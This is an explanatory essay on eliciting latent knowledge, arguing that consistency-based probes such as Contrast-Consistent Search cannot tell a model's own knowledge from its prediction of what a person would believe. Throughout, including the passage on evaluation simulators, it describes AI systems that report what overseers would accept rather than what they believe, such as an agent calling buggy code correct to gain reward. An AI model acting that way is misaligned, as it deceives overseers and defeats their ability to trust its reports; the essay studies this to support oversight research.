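# Why meaning-preserving invariances cannot separate truth from predicted human belief

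## Reporting the truth and reporting what a person would think

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Some proposed methods use no human answers. They search inside the model for something that behaves as truth must, giving the same verdict on two wordings of a statement and the opposite verdict on its negation. But a capable model may also contain a prediction of what a person would believe, and people also mostly give the same verdict on two wordings and the opposite verdict on the negation. Such a method might therefore find the prediction, and its users might mistake it for the model's own knowledge.

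### A stolen diamond

The usual example is the SmartVault, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Stopping a skilled thief takes sequences of actions too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI system chooses them. Its central part is a predictor, a model that predicts the next camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

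The footage can show the diamond in place after it has been stolen. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still there, and takes the diamond. Anyone who watches the footage will say that the diamond is on its pedestal. The predictor's output matched that footage, and if it did so because the predictor had inferred that the screen would go up, then its computation contains information about the theft, which is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras were sensible but limited, and did not want safety to depend on an endless contest between the sensors and the system being monitored.

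They wanted to ask the model instead, so they attached a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An honest "No" would be enough for the judges to reject a plan, even if they never understood how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

People can only label questions they can answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training a reporter on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and human labellers can see everything that happens. They then ask what the reporter would do with a hard scene. At least two very different reporters fit the easy scenes perfectly.

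To describe the direct translator and the human simulator, the report supposes that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it can be used to compute how probable each value is, given some observations. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the person's terms, which gives the answer the person ought to believe. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

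The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* isolates the difference with two worlds that produce identical camera footage. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, somebody has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator answers "Yes, it is on the pedestal" in both because it relies only on the footage. The direct translator answers "Yes" when the diamond is safe and "No" when it is missing.

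The easy scenes contain no such pair, because the labellers understand everything in them and believe only what is true about them. Both reporters therefore answer every question correctly and have the same loss, or measure of error. Christiano and colleagues did not think it obvious which reporter would result from gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce the loss.

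Mistakes in the labels break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that in ten of 10,000 scenes the labeller missed a well-hidden theft and wrote that the diamond was safe. The human simulator makes the same ten mistakes and scores perfectly, while the direct translator reports the ten thefts and is penalised for each. Only systematic mistakes, which a good model of the labeller could predict, have this effect; random mistakes penalise both reporters equally. Christiano and colleagues list some remedies, such as penalising an answer only where a person is confident that it is wrong. They regard label errors as the more tractable part of the problem, but even perfect labels would leave the two reporters tied.

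Labels from people with more expertise do not get rid of the human simulator either. The report considers letting one person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then write the labels. A reporter that simulated an ordinary onlooker would then be penalized, but one that simulated an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could devise would not. That reporter would fail only later, when the vault's AI found a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

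### Truth without labels

If training on human answers can produce a human simulator, one response is to train without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argued that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to write what people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. They attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they did not expect larger models to fix it. ARC had posed ELK as a theoretical problem and wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress on existing models.

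Their tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a text at each of its layers. Prompting gives access to a model's knowledge only through its output, whereas a probe, as *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) explains, works directly on the internal representations. *Don't Ask* (2026) repeats the well-known limitation that probes are correlational, which means that a probe can be accurate because it tracks something that merely accompanies the property of interest.

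Researchers normally train a probe on labelled examples. Without labels, they need another way to tell a good probe from a bad one, and the logical relations between sentences can help. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" must have the same truth value as its paraphrase, "France's capital city is Paris", and the opposite truth value to its negation, "Paris is not the capital of France". Each of these sentences is a view of the statement. Paraphrasing and negating are truth-preserving transformations, which either keep the truth value the same or flip it in a known way. Researchers can then require cross-view agreement, meaning that the probe's outputs for the different views are consistent, and they can check this without knowing which views are true. If the probe gives the original a probability of 0.9, it should give the paraphrase 0.9 and the negation 0.1.

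The demand rules out many features. A probe that detected whether a sentence mentions a city would fail, because it would give the same output for a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues relied on this when they reasoned that few features in a language model other than truth were likely to meet such requirements. Their reasoning still allows for some other features that meet them, and the human simulator is one.

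### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), builds the negation requirement into a probe's training. It starts with a set of yes-no questions without answers. It completes each question with both answers to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, but CCS receives no label showing which. CCS runs the model on both and records the activations for each.

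CCS then normalises the activations, because the halves of a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth, and the last word is far easier to detect. A probe that responded only to the last word could give every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0, which would be perfectly consistent but carry no information about cats. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half, and does the same separately for the "No" halves. CCS assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it need not be.

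The probe itself is very simple. It takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant, and passes the result through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability p between 0 and 1. CCS chooses the weights and the constant so as to minimise a loss with two terms. The consistency term is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

and it is zero exactly when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could manage that by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence term,

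min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

which is small only if at least one half gets a probability near 0. Confidence alone would not do either, since a probe could then give 0 to both halves. The loss for a pair is the sum of the two terms, and training minimises the average over all pairs.

Suppose that the probe gives the "Yes" half of the cat question 0.9 and the "No" half 0.2. The consistency term is [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)]² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Other verdicts on the same pair come out like this:

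| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), to get its final answer. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

Swapping the probabilities that the probe assigns to a statement and its negation, say 0.9 and 0.2, does not change the CCS loss, because the consistency term depends only on p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 and the other term only on the smaller of the two. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues calculated the probe's accuracy under both assignments and used the higher figure. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels. If we take one statement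 from each group, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction is false, and the group in which the probe puts the conjunction must be the false one. This procedure would work just as well on a set of human opinions, since a person who rejects one of two statements will normally reject their conjunction.

The method works better than one might expect. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, excluding a sixth model that had already trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the labels gave 83.7%. It is less clear how much the loss contributes to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% with no consistency term, by taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*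 (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the two-term objective as only partially understood, and reaches similar performance with a reformulation that has an exact solution and avoids CCS's sensitivity to its random starting point.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question. With one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that CCS does more than recover the answer a model is about to output. However, a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the model may have been reacting to odd input.

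None of these figures can separate truth from human belief, though. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) makes explicit that CCS's accuracy is measured against labels, even though CCS trains without them. The datasets ask about things like film reviews, news topics and everyday common sense, which are questions people can answer. A human simulator would therefore get full marks, just as it did on ARC's easy scenes, except that here the problem lies in the test data rather than the training data.

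Researchers still pursue this approach. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) treats CCS as one of the most representative earlier works and claims that label-free methods can match or exceed human supervision. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) still use the direct translator and the human simulator to explain the problem their training method addresses.

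Suppose the vault's model takes questions as text, so that we can run CCS on it. The thief has the diamond and the screen is up. A probe that tracked the model's own picture of the room might give "Is the diamond on the pedestal? Yes" a probability of 0.05 and the "No" version 0.95. Its loss is [0.05 − 0.05]² + 0.05² = 0.0025. A probe that tracked what a person watching the footage would believe might give 0.95 and 0.05, and its loss is also 0.0025. The two probes agree about cats but disagree about the diamond, so swapping "true" and "false" can't turn one into the other, and this problem is separate from the leftover choice of sides. Paraphrases don't help either, because a person who thinks the diamond is on the pedestal will also think the pedestal has the diamond on it.

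Christiano and colleagues described a general form of this problem a year before CCS. They wrote that a bad reporter facing consistency checks has to play a "look consistent game", and they suspected that some way of cheating at it always exists, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth on their own. They also thought this argument was far from conclusive. Researchers have since proved that a great many ways of labelling the questions pass CCS's checks, and Burns saw the method as one part of a wider programme that would have to choose among the candidates. A probe that passes every such check may still be reporting what a person would think rather than the truth.

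## Why agreement across equivalent wordings leaves the two tied

The two probes in the vault example had the same CCS loss although they disagreed about the diamond. The same tie appears whenever a loss depends only on agreement between views and a person's verdicts vary from view to view in the same way as the truth, so it isn't specific to the probabilities in the example or to the CCS formula.

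### The symmetry argument

Let v(s) be the truth value of a statement s, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let b(s) be the verdict the model predicts a person would give on s, also 1 or 0. A human simulator answers with b(s), and a direct translator answers with v(s) wherever the model's picture of the world is accurate. A transformation t turns s into another statement, t(s). For a paraphrase, v(t(s)) = v(s), and for a negation, v(t(s)) = 1 − v(s). Both kinds of transformation are truth-preserving, and each is also belief-preserving if its equation holds with b in place of v.

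Suppose a loss depends only on cross-view agreement, meaning whether the probe's verdicts match for each paraphrase and differ for each negation, and is lowest when there are no failures. If every transformation preserves both truth and belief, neither v nor b has any failures, so both get the lowest possible loss. More paraphrases, a larger model or a better optimiser would not break the tie, because the loss itself gives both the same value.

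Conversely, suppose that a loss of this kind is lower for v than for b. Their records must then differ, and since v has no failures, b must fail on some pair of views. The transformation between those views has the expected effect on the truth but a different effect on the person's verdict. So agreement can favour the truth over predicted belief only if at least one view is symmetry-breaking, meaning that it changes what the person would believe while the truth stays fixed. The argument only establishes what follows if people's beliefs are as stable as the tie requires, and whether they are is an empirical question.

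Checking for agreement can also favour a probe that predicts human belief over one that tracks the truth. Researchers choose the transformations using their own judgement of which wordings are equivalent. Someone designing checks for the vault might treat "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The camera shows the diamond on the pedestal" as two wordings of one claim. Once the thief's screen is up, the claim about the camera is true and the claim about the pedestal is false. A probe that tracks the truth then fails the check, while a probe that tracks the onlooker's beliefs passes it. This does the same harm as the mislabelled scenes in ARC's report, even though nobody has labelled anything.

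The CCS loss has a confidence term as well as an agreement term, and the confidence term can break the tie, but it favours whichever of the two is surer. Suppose the model considers the theft 90% likely, so that a direct translator gives "Yes, the diamond is there" a probability of 0.1 and "No" 0.9. These add up to 1, so the agreement term is zero and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. An onlooker who has no reason to suspect a screen might be 99% sure that the diamond is there, and a probe that tracks the onlooker would have a loss of 0.01² = 0.0001. If the model were sure and the onlooker hesitated, the direct translator would have the lower loss.

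### Eight questions in three wordings

In a small example, we can count what each requirement removes. Suppose we ask eight questions about the vault just after the theft. The thief's film shows an intact room and happens to be accurate about everything except the diamond.

| Statement | Truth | Onlooker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | False | True |
| The diamond is inside the vault | False | True |
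| The vault door is shut | True | True |
| The lights are on | True | True |
| The pedestal is upright | True | True |
| The alarm is ringing | False | False |
| A guard is in the room | False | False |
| The floor is under water | False | False |

Writing each of these eight questions in three wordings gives 24 statements, or 48 sentences with their negations. If a probe could label every sentence freely, there would be 2⁴⁸ possible labellings. Negation-consistency means that each statement's label determines the label of its negation, which leaves 2²⁴ labellings, about 16.8 million. If the three wordings of a question must also agree, each question has only one free label, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 labellings.

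Paraphrase removes all but one in 65,536 of the labellings that negation allowed, including any that depend on sentence length or on a word, such as "vault", that appears in one wording but not in another. But the columns of truths and of the onlooker's verdicts are both among the 256 that remain, and both have zero loss. Adding more wordings would not reduce the 256. With ten wordings per question, negation would allow 2⁸⁰ labellings, and paraphrase would again cut them to 2⁸.

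The remaining unused requirement is that answers to *different* questions should fit together. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the CCS loss in this direction, to any number n of interrelated events, each with m wordings. The vault example has n = 8 and m = 3.

### What logic adds

The pedestal stands inside the vault, so if the diamond is on the pedestal, it is inside the vault. Under this rule, a labelling cannot mark the first statement in the table true and the next one false. A quarter of the 256 labellings do that, so 192 remain. In reality the diamond is neither on the pedestal nor in the vault, while the onlooker thinks it is both. Both the facts and the onlooker's belief satisfy the rule.

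Asking further questions may not expose the onlooker's mistake. Suppose we add the statement "There is a screen in front of the camera", along with the rule that if there is no screen and the footage shows a diamond, there is a diamond. The onlooker mistakenly says that there is no screen, so their answers still satisfy the rule. People who are wrong about one thing tend to be wrong about related things in a consistent way, and a logical rule can only be used to check consistency.

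Soon after CCS appeared, Hänni explained in a post on behalf of a small research team how this extension could go beyond negation, by looking for a feature that is coherent under every inference rule of a logical theory. Modus ponens, for example, takes us from A and "if A then B" to B. Hänni rephrased it as the requirement that at least one of A, "if A then B" and not-B must be false, which can serve as a term in a loss. He also gave a probabilistic version, in which a set of probabilities is coherent if it could come from a single probability distribution over all the situations that the theory permits.

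Hänni also noted that when every probability is 0 or 1, passing all these tests guarantees that the theory has a model, in the logician's sense of a possible situation in which the sentences have exactly those truth values. The actual state of the vault is one possible situation, and the one the onlooker imagines, with the diamond under the lights and no screen in the room, is another. An opinion can therefore pass without being true, as long as it describes a way things could have been.

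He compared the approach to the coherence theory of truth, which holds that truth consists in beliefs fitting together. Adding some labelled examples, such as "2 + 2 = 4" being true, would then be like adding constraints from the rival correspondence theory, which holds that truth consists in matching the facts. If labellers correctly mark the six statements in the table that an onlooker gets right, their labels leave only three of the 192 candidate labellings.

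| Requirements so far | Labellings left | Truth among them? | Onlooker's verdicts among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2⁴⁸ | Yes | Yes |
| A negation gets the opposite verdict | 2²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| The three wordings agree | 256 | Yes | Yes |
| On the pedestal implies inside the vault | 192 | Yes | Yes |
| Correct labels for the other six questions | 3 | Yes | Yes |

In the three remaining cases, the diamond is gone, on its pedestal, or elsewhere in the vault. Separating truth from predicted human belief would require labels for the diamond questions, and an onlooker would get those labels wrong.

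Searching a model for its preferences raises the same difficulty as searching it for truth. Hänni considered looking for a feature that obeys the standard axioms of rational choice between lotteries, but saw that ranking lotteries by the expected value of *any* quantity would obey them. The search could therefore return a ranking by expected rainfall instead of the model's preferences. He thought it might take special prompting or further training to make the right feature stand out.

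Coherence is still a useful requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes it among its criteria for attributing beliefs to language models. A method that gives different answers for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" is measuring something about the sentences, not a belief about the cup. But Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence "on its own" too weak to identify representations that resemble beliefs, and the three remaining labellings are a small example of that weakness.

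### Two theorems about CCS

Everything so far has been about two particular candidates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something much broader about CCS. Their Theorem 1 starts with any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the true answer, or the answer a person would give, or the result of a coin toss. For each question q, with its "Yes" half x⁺ and "No" half x⁻, define a probe by

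p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged answer is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q). Labels assigned by coin toss get exactly the same CCS loss as the true labels. The possible coin-toss labellings are the 2²⁴ labellings of the vault example, since CCS treats each wording as a separate question.

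The sigmoid in a real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, and Theorem 2 covers this case. It applies to any trained probe, whatever its loss, and any target labelling g. On each question where the probe's verdict differs from g, we replace each of the two outputs p with 1 − p, and we leave all other outputs unchanged. The altered probe gives the verdicts in g and has the same loss as the original.

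The earlier probe gave the cat question 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", for an averaged answer of 0.85. If g requires the opposite answer, the outputs become 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged answer falls to 0.15. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

The original confidence term, however, changes from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. That term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. As a result, a probe forced to give every input the same output would do best with 0.4, when one would expect 0.5 or at least something symmetric around it. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this downward bias, and proved Theorem 2 for a corrected version, whose confidence term is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this correction, the confidence term is 0.01 and the total loss is 0.02 both before and after.

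The result does not really depend on the correction. Swapping the probabilities of the two halves on any question reverses the verdict on that question and leaves the original loss unchanged. We can therefore get any labelling we like, without changing that loss, by swapping them only on the questions where we want a different answer.

### Existing, being expressible and being learned

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe with the right outputs exists as a mathematical function. They acknowledge that their theorems do not show that a linear probe, such as the one CCS trains, can compute that function, or that training would find it.

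Whether a linear probe can express a labelling depends partly on the size of the dataset. The probe has one weight per activation, possibly thousands in all, which is enough to fit almost any labelling of 24 statements, but not of a million. With a large dataset, the activations must contain a direction that represents whether the answer just given is the one that h assigns. A direction that only recorded h(q) would push the "Yes" half and the "No" half the same way, but CCS requires them to move in opposite ways.

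There is no reason to expect a direction like that for coin tosses. There might be one for the truth, marking whether a completed answer is correct, and a model that predicts what people write could well have one for whether a given person would accept the answer. So the fact that a labelling can exist without being expressible as a direction offers some protection against arbitrary labellings, but rather little against predicted belief.

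Which of the expressible probes CCS learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to settle on one solution among several that fit. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible influences, and they know of no robust argument that any of these leads to knowledge. Their theorems remove one reason to expect CCS to succeed, namely that its loss describes something special about truth. The theorems do not predict that CCS will fail, because the biases could still favour knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues liken this to a finding by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that disentangled representations, in which each part of a model's internal code tracks a separate factor of the data, also seem impossible to identify without supervision.

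*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses these biases to answer the objection that a method which maximises coherence could settle on any "coherent-but-false" set of answers, such as a conspiracy theory. It argues that a language model has already learned a great deal from its training text, and that most such sets contradict the text and so score poorly from the start. On this account, much of the selection comes from pretraining and the rest from coherence.

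That seems a fair answer to the worry about conspiracy theories, but a weaker one to the worry about human simulators, because people wrote most of the training text and an accurate prediction of what people believe does not contradict that text. Another part of the reply is that false ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, usually fail when they meet new observations. That may be right about history, but it depends on observations that conflict with the old beliefs, and in the vault the thief has made sure that none reach the camera.

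### Will stricter tests help?

Theorems 1 and 2 concern a loss that checks only negation and confidence, so a natural response is to add more checks. Farquhar and colleagues expected that methods with more consistency requirements could avoid the most trivial distractions. In one of their experiments, the distraction was a random word at the end of each prompt, which a further check could plausibly rule out.

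They conjectured, however, that adding more consistency properties would not separate the truth from the beliefs of other agents. A powerful model should be able to simulate what other agents believe, because this helps it predict what they will do and write. An agent's beliefs have most of the structure of knowledge. They mostly survive rewording, flip under negation, and follow at least simple logic. So the features that represent them will "naturally satisfy" whatever consistency properties researchers take from knowledge.

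The conjecture has two parts, which need different kinds of support. The first is that models contain features for the beliefs of others, in a form that a probe can read. This is a claim about how neural networks happen to work, and Farquhar and colleagues offered it as speculation, with some support from probes that seemed to track a fictional character's opinion. The second is that such features pass the added tests. The symmetry argument partly supports this, since it shows that an agent's beliefs must pass any test that preserves them, but it doesn't show which tests preserve them. The conjecture also covers more than the vault case, because the agent need not be the overseer. A feature for what a conspiracy theorist or a careful scientist believes would also be a candidate.

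Later work has not overturned the conjecture. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* presents a way to remove distracting features from the activations before the search begins, but the method does not separate a model's general knowledge from knowledge the model is simulating. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most of the methods they tried followed whichever feature was most salient. They left consistency properties more sophisticated than those of CCS to future work.

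### A parallel result for labelled feedback

The human simulator first came up as a problem for training on human answers, and there are now theorems about that version of the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a causal influence diagram to represent training. This is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an AI agent's decisions and the rewards for them. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather. The developers have readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, but none for sunshine, so they cannot reward an answer about sunshine for being true, only for matching what an evaluator concludes from the evidence.

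Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the answer the agent considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a committee or another program. Their theorems are about robustly capable agents, which, in every situation under consideration, choose the available policy that earns the most reward.

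Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose an engineer grades an agent's judgements of code and nearly always overlooks a certain kind of bug. When the agent sees code with that bug, the code is most likely incorrect, but the engineer will most likely judge it correct. The agent gets more reward by answering "correct", so a robustly capable agent gives that answer without believing it. The theorem is a formal counterpart of ARC's ten mislabelled scenes, but it has some technical restrictions, for instance that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

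In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. The proof compares two possible goals, giving the most probable true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The two answers coincide throughout training, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that perfectly pursues agreement with the evaluator everywhere therefore also performs perfectly in training by the standard of truth, but outside training it repeats the evaluator's errors. Friedl and colleagues conclude that training may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

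The conclusion requires the training strategy to be indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could output any of them. A strategy that kept training until the agent reached some standard of performance would not be indifferent between a competent agent and an incompetent one, but it would still be indifferent between the honest agent and the evaluation simulator, because both meet the standard. This condition already contains much of the conclusion, and the main work of the proof is to show that the simulator is one of the agents it covers. Theorem 5.2 also does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It would not apply to a training procedure with a known bias towards honest agents, just as the worry that Farquhar and colleagues raised would not apply to a probe-training procedure with a known bias towards knowledge.

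These theorems do not prove that agreement across wordings cannot find the truth. They are about agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback on their behaviour, while CCS has no evaluator and uses a model's activations. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general lemma about training that is ambiguous between two goals, but it does not apply to CCS as it stands, because their definition of ambiguity requires both goals to have the same set of best policies. In the vault example, a reward for consistency alone would make all 256 labellings best, whereas a reward for truth would make only one best.

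Under labelled feedback, honesty and simulation tie only while the evaluator is right. Once training includes a question that the evaluator predictably gets wrong, the simulator scores better. Cross-view agreement uses no labels, so its tie does not depend on the person being right about anything. The onlooker is wrong about two of the eight questions in the vault, and both are in the training data, but the loss is still zero for truth and for belief.

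## The reply that truth can be picked out from a few simple candidates

The theorems about CCS allow any labelling, but a model would not compute most of them. If a model's activations contained only a handful of features that behave like truth, a search for consistency could find them all, and it would remain only to choose one. Burns (2022) made this argument in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, in the same month that Burns and colleagues published CCS.

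He wrote about "GPT-n", an imagined future language model that predicts news articles from their publication dates so well that it can predict next year's news. Such a model would know things that no person knows. He granted that it would presumably also represent something like "what a human would say", because it learned by predicting human text, and that CCS as published might find that feature instead of the model's belief. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and had no separate feature for what the model itself thinks. If so, CCS was finding human opinion in those models, and its accuracy on them is no evidence about which feature it would find in a model that has both.

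Burns therefore needed a reason to expect the extra feature in GPT-n. Suppose its prompt contained many questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer. A good predictor should infer that the writer answers such questions correctly, and should therefore answer new ones correctly when it can. To do so, it would have to represent whether an answer is true, much as existing models represent the sentiment of a text because sentiment helps predict the next words. Nobody has those correct answers, but Burns thought it might be enough if the model assigned a real chance to the text having a truthful writer with superhuman knowledge. A commenter suspected that text prediction would only ever require a feature for what generally accurate authors would say. Burns thought this was likely right in many settings, but was counting on others where representing the truth itself improves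 predictions.

### Counting the candidates

Burns expected truth-like features to be few because most possible ones would be of little use to a model. On a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. To list the features, Burns proposed running something like CCS to find one, then repeatedly searching for others that also have low loss but are decorrelated with those already found. If the model's belief is on the list, only the information needed to pick it out is missing.

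That is not much information. A bit is the answer to one yes-no question, and k bits can distinguish between 2ᵏ candidates.

| Candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 256 (the vault labellings left after negation and paraphrase) | 8 |
| 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 |

Burns usually pictured one to three bits remaining, or two to eight candidates, and thought ten bits would probably not be very different. He suggested that narrowing the candidates this far might be almost the full problem.

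But even a few missing bits can be hard to get. One correct answer about the diamond would be enough to choose between the model's belief and the onlooker's, but the onlooker can't supply it.

The listing procedure would also exclude the truth if it found the onlooker's verdicts first and then accepted only verdicts uncorrelated with them. A person's beliefs are strongly correlated with the truth because the two agree about nearly everything. In the vault they agree on six of the eight questions, which gives a correlation of 0.5 over the statements and their negations. If they disagreed on only one question in a hundred, the correlation would be 0.98. Burns offered the procedure as a rough sketch, though, and a milder version would require only that each new probe use a different direction in the activations.

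Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried the milder version, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. He ran CCS repeatedly, keeping each new probe's direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of the directions often made good probes too, so Roger argued that singling out the model's belief would take at least 20 bits, with one bit per direction to specify whether to include it.

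Burns replied that he was more interested in how many of these directions were functionally different. If they all sorted statements into roughly the same two groups, he would treat them as one candidate. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, which gives him some support. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one running from the average false statement to the average true one, cut the accuracy of new probes to about 50%. He took this to mean that the 20 directions were not just copies of one another. A commenter disagreed, and the objection seems right. The directions could classify statements almost identically because they share a signal, and removing that signal would then affect all of them at once.

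It is harder to say what this means for human belief, because Roger used standard datasets like those in the CCS paper, on which the truth and a good prediction of human belief also produce nearly the same two groups. Merging functionally equivalent directions on these datasets would therefore merge the two features that the list is supposed to keep apart. The probes were not always truth-like by CCS's own measure, since their loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss for answering 0.4 to everything.

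Another commenter on Burns's post gave a reason to expect far more candidates. Suppose the model's activations record the eight facts about the vault on eight separate neurons, with +1 if a statement asserts the fact and −1 if it denies it. A probe that weights each neuron by +1 or −1, in any pattern, will give opposite outputs for every statement and its negation. There are 2⁸ = 256 such patterns, one for each of the labellings that survived paraphrase, and with hundreds of facts the number is astronomical. The commenter thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real networks to store facts in groups, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. The truth might then be one combination of groups among a huge number. A network could have this many candidates even with too few parameters to store each one, because it stores only the groups and a probe can form the combinations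 by weighting them.

The same commenter suggested a way to use the candidates without choosing between them. An overseer could reject any plan that at least one prominent, consistent feature separates from plans that are obviously fine. In the vault, the onlooker's feature would not flag the theft but the model's belief would, so the overseer would reject the plan. The overseer would also reject some safe plans that merely look bad. Christiano and colleagues had given similar practical advice to train a variety of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They warned that this stops working once the reporters are selected for diversity. Burns's listing procedure does select features that differ from earlier ones, and if the list grew to include all 256 labellings, every plan would fail on at least one feature.

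### Questions on which people have no opinion

Suppose the list does come down to two features, one for what a human would say and one for what GPT-n believes. Burns had a test for telling which is which, which he credited to Beth Barnes. People know less than GPT-n, so there should be questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On those questions, the human feature should give a probability near 50%, something like "I don't know", while the model's belief should be a confident yes or no.

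The test can fail on the SmartVault's diamond question because the onlooker's confidence that the diamond is there can match the model's confidence that it is gone, which leaves no difference to measure. A commenter raised the general objection that people are likely to be confident and wrong when they think they have all the relevant facts. Burns agreed that this is often the case, but answered that we can choose test questions on which we know people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

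In the vault, we could ask about the wiring. Suppose the predictor has computed whether wire 4,117 is live, because its predictions about the actuators depend on this, and the onlooker has no idea. The human feature gives 0.5 and the model's belief gives 0.98, so we keep the confident feature and use it to answer the question about the diamond.

This is a good reply, but it requires the same feature to encode the model's beliefs about both wires and diamonds. A third feature might encode people's belief where they have one and the model's belief otherwise.

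| Probability of "Yes" | Model's belief | What the onlooker would say | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is wire 4,117 live? | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mixed feature passes the confidence test but gives the wrong answer about the diamond. Burns could reply that a model would have no reason to compute anything so contrived. This may be right for a model that only predicts text. It is less clear for a model also trained to give answers that raters approve of, because raters tend to approve of true answers except where they already have a view, and there they approve of answers that match it.

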